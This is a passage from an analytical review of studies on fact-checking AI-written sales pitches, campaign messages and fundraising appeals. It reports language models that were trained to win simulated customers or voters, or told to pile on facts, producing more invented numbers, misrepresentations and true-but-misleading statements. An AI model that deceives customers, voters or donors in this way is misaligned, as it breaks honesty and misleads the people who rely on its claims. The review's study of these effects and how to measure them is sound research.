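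The medical part of this review is probably the hardest to automate. A verifier can confirm that a brochure reports a study's result correctly, but a medical reviewer also has to decide whether the study was good enough to support the claim. An FDA official at the conference gave the example of a tool that reports 100 papers calling a substance dangerous and three calling it safe, without considering which studies were better, even though the three could be the only careful ones.

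### Reusing approved claims

A company can reduce review by keeping a list of claims that people have already approved. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* describes such a list at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Each claim has passed legal review and has a reference number that leads to the technical documents behind it. Staff can reuse a claim for a similar version of the product or in another sales channel. New wording from a language model still needs technical tests and legal review.

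This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, provided that somebody checks whether the approval still applies. A new version of the headphones may have a smaller battery, for instance. Reviewers also approve the claims on the list one at a time, so the two headphone lines that mislead together could both be on it. Someone still has to read the finished advertisement as a whole, even if every line is already approved.

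## What claim checks have found in sales, campaign and fundraising text

Some researchers check persuasive text against the source the model received, and others check it against the web. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou gave their checker the product description, candidate biography or news article behind each text. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model search the web for evidence on each claim, both in their 2025 study of political conversations and in their 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also used web searches to check chatbots that argued for candidates in three national elections.

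The error rates from these studies can't be ranked against each other because each study counts a different kind of error. A claim can agree with its source and still be false, or be true without appearing in the source.

| Study | Text | Evidence | What gets a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | sales pitches, campaign statements, social media posts | the supplied source | the whole text |
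| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | political conversations | the web | each claim |
| Lin and colleagues | conversations about candidates and a ballot measure | the web | each message |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | political and fundraising conversations | the web | each claim |

### Training models to win customers and voters

El and Zou worked with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the sales task, they used Amazon's descriptions of electronic products, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models had to write a one-paragraph pitch "while staying true to the provided description". The election task used biographies of candidates for the US Congress, in the same numbers and with a similar instruction.

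Some of the descriptions given to the models contained little information about the product. The description for a refurbished Samsung watch explains Amazon's refurbishment scheme, and the watch's features appear only in the product title. A model writing an attractive paragraph from such a record could easily add details that aren't in it.

The model wrote two versions for each product or candidate. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 customers or voters, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated customer or voter wrote some thoughts about the two versions and chose one.

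El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the simpler method, the model learned to produce the version that most of the audience had chosen. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. If $a$ is the source, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two versions, $m_w$ is the winner and $t_i$ is what audience member $i$ wrote, the second method minimizes

$$-\log \pi(m_w \mid a) - \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

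Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a text. The simpler method uses only the first term. Neither term rewards accuracy, so they penalize a false claim only if the audience dislikes it. The audience made its choice without seeing the product description.

The trained models then competed with their untrained versions. In sales, Llama won about 56% of contests after either kind of training, but Qwen won barely more than 50%. El and Zou also showed people pitches that Llama had written for 49 products before training and after training with comments. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

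### Five more flagged pitches in a thousand

GPT-4o checked each pitch against its source for misrepresentation by answering a yes-or-no question. It checked each set of texts three times, and the table gives the average share of pitches flagged. The table includes results from a second simulated audience, whose members had only an age, sex, education, income and place of residence.

| Audience | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
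|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character biographies | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Character biographies | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | 1.17% | 1.27% | 1.24% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | 2.44% | 2.70% | 3.58% |

Qwen's increase from 0.91% to 1.43% is a relative rise of 57%, but amounts to about five more flagged pitches out of 1,024. If the flags were independent, chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by about five. The three repetitions don't measure this variation, because they repeat only the check. To measure it, El and Zou would have had to train the models again or use more products.

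Each of the eight trained versions in the table had a higher rate than its untrained model, which is some evidence of a real effect. But each untrained model is the baseline for two trained versions, so one unusually low baseline produces two apparent increases. The average rate across the table rose from 1.7% to 2.1%, which could also be due to chance.

The untrained models' error rates give a rough idea of the noise, because they shouldn't depend on which audience later sees the texts. GPT-4o flagged 1.66% of the untrained Qwen's social media posts for invented numbers in the first set of experiments and 2.70% in the second, a 63% rise without any training. The clearest effect of training was in the same task, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79% after training with comments, though training lowered Llama's rate.

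In the election task, the share of statements with numbers that weren't in the biography rose from 5.70% to 6.97% for Qwen trained on winners, and from 5.08% to 6.41% for Llama. Populist language, such as "take back", also became more common. Such language may matter to a campaign's reviewers, but a claim check would normally discard it because it isn't a factual error.

### Pairs of figures from different training runs

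The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs each gain in persuasion with a rise in misbehaviour. Two of its three pairs combine results from different training runs:

| Pair in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the rise | Figures from a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, winners only | Llama, with comments | 6.3 and 5.7%, or 5.9 and 14.0% |
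| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation | Llama, with comments | Qwen, winners only | 4.9 and 26.2%, or 2.4 and 22.3% |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation | Qwen, with comments | Qwen, with comments | as in the abstract |

The mixing makes the sales pair look worse than the run that won the most customers, but it slightly understates the rise in invented numbers for the run that won the most votes. El and Zou kept the same figures in their abstract for the 2026 ICML, a machine learning conference.

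The "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained Llama won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one, in which simulated customers had to choose one of the two. Nobody bought anything, and a real shopper could have left without buying either product.

El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between persuasion and misbehaviour in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only three versions of a model, one untrained and two trained. With so few data points, the correlation will almost always be strong if both trained versions are slightly more persuasive and are flagged slightly more often for misbehaviour.

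### What twenty pitches can show about the checker

El and Zou tested each of their checks on 20 texts, ten positive and ten negative. For misrepresentation, GPT-4o and the human labels agreed on eight of the positives and all ten negatives. This most naturally means that GPT-4o flagged ten texts and people confirmed eight. But the published table lists the two disagreements as misses, which would mean that people found misrepresentation in ten pitches and GPT-4o caught eight of them.

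False alarms can't be very common on either reading, because GPT-4o raised so few flags. Even if every flag on the untrained Qwen's pitches was wrong, only about 1% of those pitches would have drawn a false alarm.

Misses are another matter. If the ten negatives were pitches that GPT-4o had passed, all of them were sound. But if as many as 26% of the passed pitches were bad, ten random ones would still all be sound about 5% of the time:

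$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

The true rate of misrepresentation could therefore be around 1% or above 20%. A low figure would be surprising, because some of the product descriptions contain so little information. Huang and colleagues counted about four faults per text in the test that turned technical reports into advertisements. The checker in that test also looked for omissions and exaggerations.

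The comparison before and after training can still be right if GPT-4o missed the same share of bad pitches both times. But if 4.5% of the pitches were bad both before and after training, and GPT-4o caught 20% of them before and 32% after, the flag rate would rise from 0.9% to 1.4%, as it did for Qwen, without any change in honesty.

This could happen if training made the pitches more specific. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. The version trained on winning pitches called the materials "high-quality", and the version trained with comments called them "soft and flexible silicone". The product description doesn't mention silicone, so that claim is easy to catch, while a checker may let "high-quality" pass. The standard correction for a checker's errors would require separate human labels for the trained and untrained models, which El and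 Zou didn't collect.

The question also fits sales pitches poorly. GPT-4o had to judge whether the pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize conduct" that is likely to be unfair or deceptive under US law. A pitch that mentions an invented silicone case doesn't literally recommend any conduct. GPT-4o evidently applied the question more loosely, but a single yes or no doesn't show how loosely. The election check has the opposite problem because it covered only numbers. An invented endorsement would pass, while "three decades of service" might be flagged even if the dates in the biography support it.

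A checker that split the pitches into atomic claims and gave each claim a verdict with a quotation would have avoided most of these difficulties. At roughly five claims per pitch, each set of texts would have needed about 5,000 verdicts, which is a manageable number.

### More votes without more invented numbers

The second audience tests whether pressure to persuade leads to misbehaviour in general or only with certain listeners. Training improved the models' results more with this audience. In elections, the average gain over the untrained model was 4.8 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the method, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the audience of characters.

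The share of campaign statements with invented numbers did not change on average, though it should have risen if persuasion depended on them. For Qwen, the share fell by 12% with one method and rose by 8% with the other, while for Llama it rose by 2% with both. Populist language increased with both audiences. Misrepresentation in sales also increased, with an average relative rise of 29% with the first audience and 18% with the second.

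El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to most people, while invented facts may work only on audiences with a particular outlook. That is possible, but noise explains changes this small at least as well. The safest conclusion from *Moloch's Bargain* is that training on an audience's preferences can make a model more persuasive without making it more honest, and sometimes makes it less honest.

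### Accuracy across 466,769 political claims

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is much larger and checks claims individually. Almost 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o listed the checkable claims in each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% were.

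Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages. Their results correlated with the automated ones at 0.87 for the number of claims in a message and 0.84 for its accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These are good results, but they don't show that the 81% is right. A checker that passed claims that should fail, and so rated every message 15 points too high, would still produce ratings that correlate perfectly with the fact-checkers' ratings.

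The researchers also chose messages whose ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100. That makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be with ordinary messages, most of which were fairly accurate. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so we can't tell from them whether the checker works as well on text from other models. The scale has no option for "not found", so a true but obscure claim may get a low rating, and count as inaccurate, if the search finds no evidence for it.

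When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, so a typical conversation contained roughly ten inaccurate claims rather than about two.

The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models made 22.5 claims on average, and 30.0% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the models made 5.6 claims on average, and 16.0% were inaccurate.

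Larger and newer models had this problem too. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out over two years later. All these models are now out of date, and the accuracy of newer ones may be quite different. Still, the pattern is a good reason to test a model with the exact instructions it will be given in use, because the same model can be much less accurate when its instructions ask for more facts.

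### Why inaccuracy rises with persuasion

These results could mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. Alternatively, making more claims could be what persuades people, and inaccuracy could be a by-product, because a model that makes more claims may run short of facts it can state accurately. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert stresses that neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues claim that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

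In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information would make it more persuasive. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Because the model hardly followed the instruction, the test provides little evidence about the effect of lying.

Their second test is better. For every combination of model, instructions and training, they related the average change in people's attitudes, $\Delta$, to the total number of claims, $T$, and the number of inaccurate claims, $I$:

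$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_I I$$

Because the equation holds the total fixed, $\beta_I$ estimates the effect of replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one. It would be positive if false claims were more persuasive, but it was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments.

False claims may still help a persuader. In a separate analysis, each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points on the 100-point attitude scale. If inaccurate claims work about as well as accurate ones, a model that has run out of true claims can still become more persuasive by adding false ones. The inaccuracy can fairly be called a "by-product", but rewarding a model only for persuasion does nothing to discourage it.

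The 2026 study supports this account with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the message length and typing speed of expert debaters, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. The limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the result doesn't establish which of them mattered.

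Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness ($R^2 = 0.89$), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that claims persuade people whether or not they are accurate. Measurement error could also explain the difference. Counting accurate claims takes an extra automated step, and mistakes in that step would weaken the relationship even if only accurate claims persuaded anyone. With 13 groups, the two explanations are hard to separate.

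People's ratings after each conversation are more convincing. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Inaccuracy had a near-zero correlation (0.05) with people's suspicion that their partner had lied, and errors by the automated checker don't explain why it was so low. If the checker's ratings were about as good as in 2025, correcting for its errors would raise the correlation only to about 0.06.

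The sales results fit the same explanation. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the preferred Llama model's pitches, so it would have flagged about one of the 49 that people saw. One pitch can't explain a 56% preference across the whole set. Misrepresentations that GPT-4o missed could have contributed, but most of the advantage probably came from better writing or more appealing details.

A 2025 result suggests that inaccuracy can be reduced without losing much persuasion, as would be expected if it is mainly a by-product. Training open models on examples of successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left the models about as persuasive as before. Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies made the same models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. Accuracy therefore depends on the training method, and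 it has to be measured separately because it can't be inferred from sales or votes.

Telling a model to avoid facts doesn't seem to make its text more accurate. In their Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues instructed some chatbots not to use facts and evidence, and those chatbots' messages scored almost five points lower for accuracy than the others'. A model that can't cite figures may still make broad statements about a candidate's record, and those can be wrong too.

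### Accuracy by candidate

Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A web-search model from Perplexity rated the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues reported that, in all three countries, the chatbots supporting the candidate on the political right made more inaccurate claims.

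The accuracy gap was largest in the US, where messages for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than messages for Kamala Harris. It was about six points in Poland and about two in Canada under the standard instructions. In a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the messages for and against were about equally accurate, with a median score of 90.

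The published regression implies that the US gap shrank from about 35 points in the first message to nine in the fourth, mainly because the messages for Trump became more accurate. Checking only the opening messages would therefore have shown a much larger gap than checking whole conversations.

The researchers then had 12 other models write opening messages for 400 of the participants. Every model's messages for Trump scored lower, by 48.7 points on average, so the gap wasn't limited to one chatbot. But the same company's model rated all of these messages, so the ratings could still be biased.

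In one of two tests of the ratings, Lin and colleagues had a Perplexity model rate 207 news articles. Its scores correlated with those of three professional fact-checkers at 0.79, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.62. That is reassuring, but the test used a different Perplexity model from the one that rated the US messages, and a news article is a different kind of text from a chatbot's argument for a candidate.

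The second test used 80 statements from the US experiment. About 800 people, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, said how much they agreed with the model's evaluation, and on average they leaned towards agreement for every statement. Like the company reviewers who could see an automated checker's findings, they may have agreed more readily because they could already see the evaluation.

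The published examples suggest that the score mixes accuracy with one-sidedness. A paragraph that credited Trump's tax reforms with economic growth got 25, partly for "a biased selection of facts". One about his promise to protect Social Security got 75. The model rated it accurate but deducted points for omitting his earlier, less consistent statements. A paragraph that praised Harris for consistency also got 25, because she had changed her position on several issues. But one that used a poll about women in politics to present Harris as a "compelling choice" got 100.

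Some of these deductions are for misleading omissions, which an ordinary claim check would miss. The model made them inconsistently, so nobody can tell how much of the 22.5 points comes from false statements and how much from selective ones. Separate scores would have been more useful, because a campaign could correct a false figure but might reasonably refuse to add its opponent's best argument.

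The cause of the gap is also uncertain. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". Nature Asia (2025) quotes them as saying this can happen "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". The models' training text may contain better evidence for some positions than for others, or the search may find more criticism of one candidate. The scores are for messages that chatbots wrote on the candidates' behalf, which neither campaign had supplied or approved. If a campaign gave a model the candidate's biography and policy platform, both the errors and the gap could be quite different.

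### A fundraising appeal with no published accuracy rate

In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each try to persuade people to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

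People who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had talked about something unrelated. The canvassers raised donations by about seven pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation detectably affected how much they gave.

The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. A charity most needs to check these claims, because donors rely on them and can't easily test them. The article reports how much people gave and how they rated their conversation partner, but not an accuracy rate for the fundraising conversations. In the political experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

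Even a perfect web check could miss a misleading omission. Suppose an appeal says, "A sachet of emergency food costs 30 pence" (an invented figure), and a supplier's website confirms the price. If delivering the sachet costs another £2, a donor who expects 30 pence to feed a child is mistaken. To find the problem, the checker would need the charity's accounts, which show the delivery cost, and would have to look for what the appeal had left out.

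### True claims that nobody tested for false impressions

None of these four studies measured misleading implication separately. El and Zou's question about deceptive practices was broad enough to include it, but their results don't distinguish an invented feature from a true statement that misleads. Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues rated claims one at a time, so a chatbot that gave 37 accurate facts in favour of a policy and left out the most important fact against it would have scored 100%.

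This omission matters more because the number of claims predicts persuasion so well. A model that makes 37 claims has many chances to select and arrange true ones, and selection is the obvious way to stay persuasive if accuracy checks become stricter. The shopping experiments in *Machine Bullshit* make this possibility worth taking seriously, because paltering (misleading people with true statements) increased after training to please customers.

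The studies also gave trivial and serious errors the same weight, and did not test whether people came away with false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved, but opinions can move for good or bad reasons.

Experiments like theirs could measure false beliefs with little extra work, since participants already answer surveys before and after each conversation. Researchers could add a few factual questions on the issue, such as how much a policy would cost or what share of a donation reaches families. They would also need a control group, as in the survey experiments on advertisements. That group could talk with a chatbot required to include the most important qualifications.
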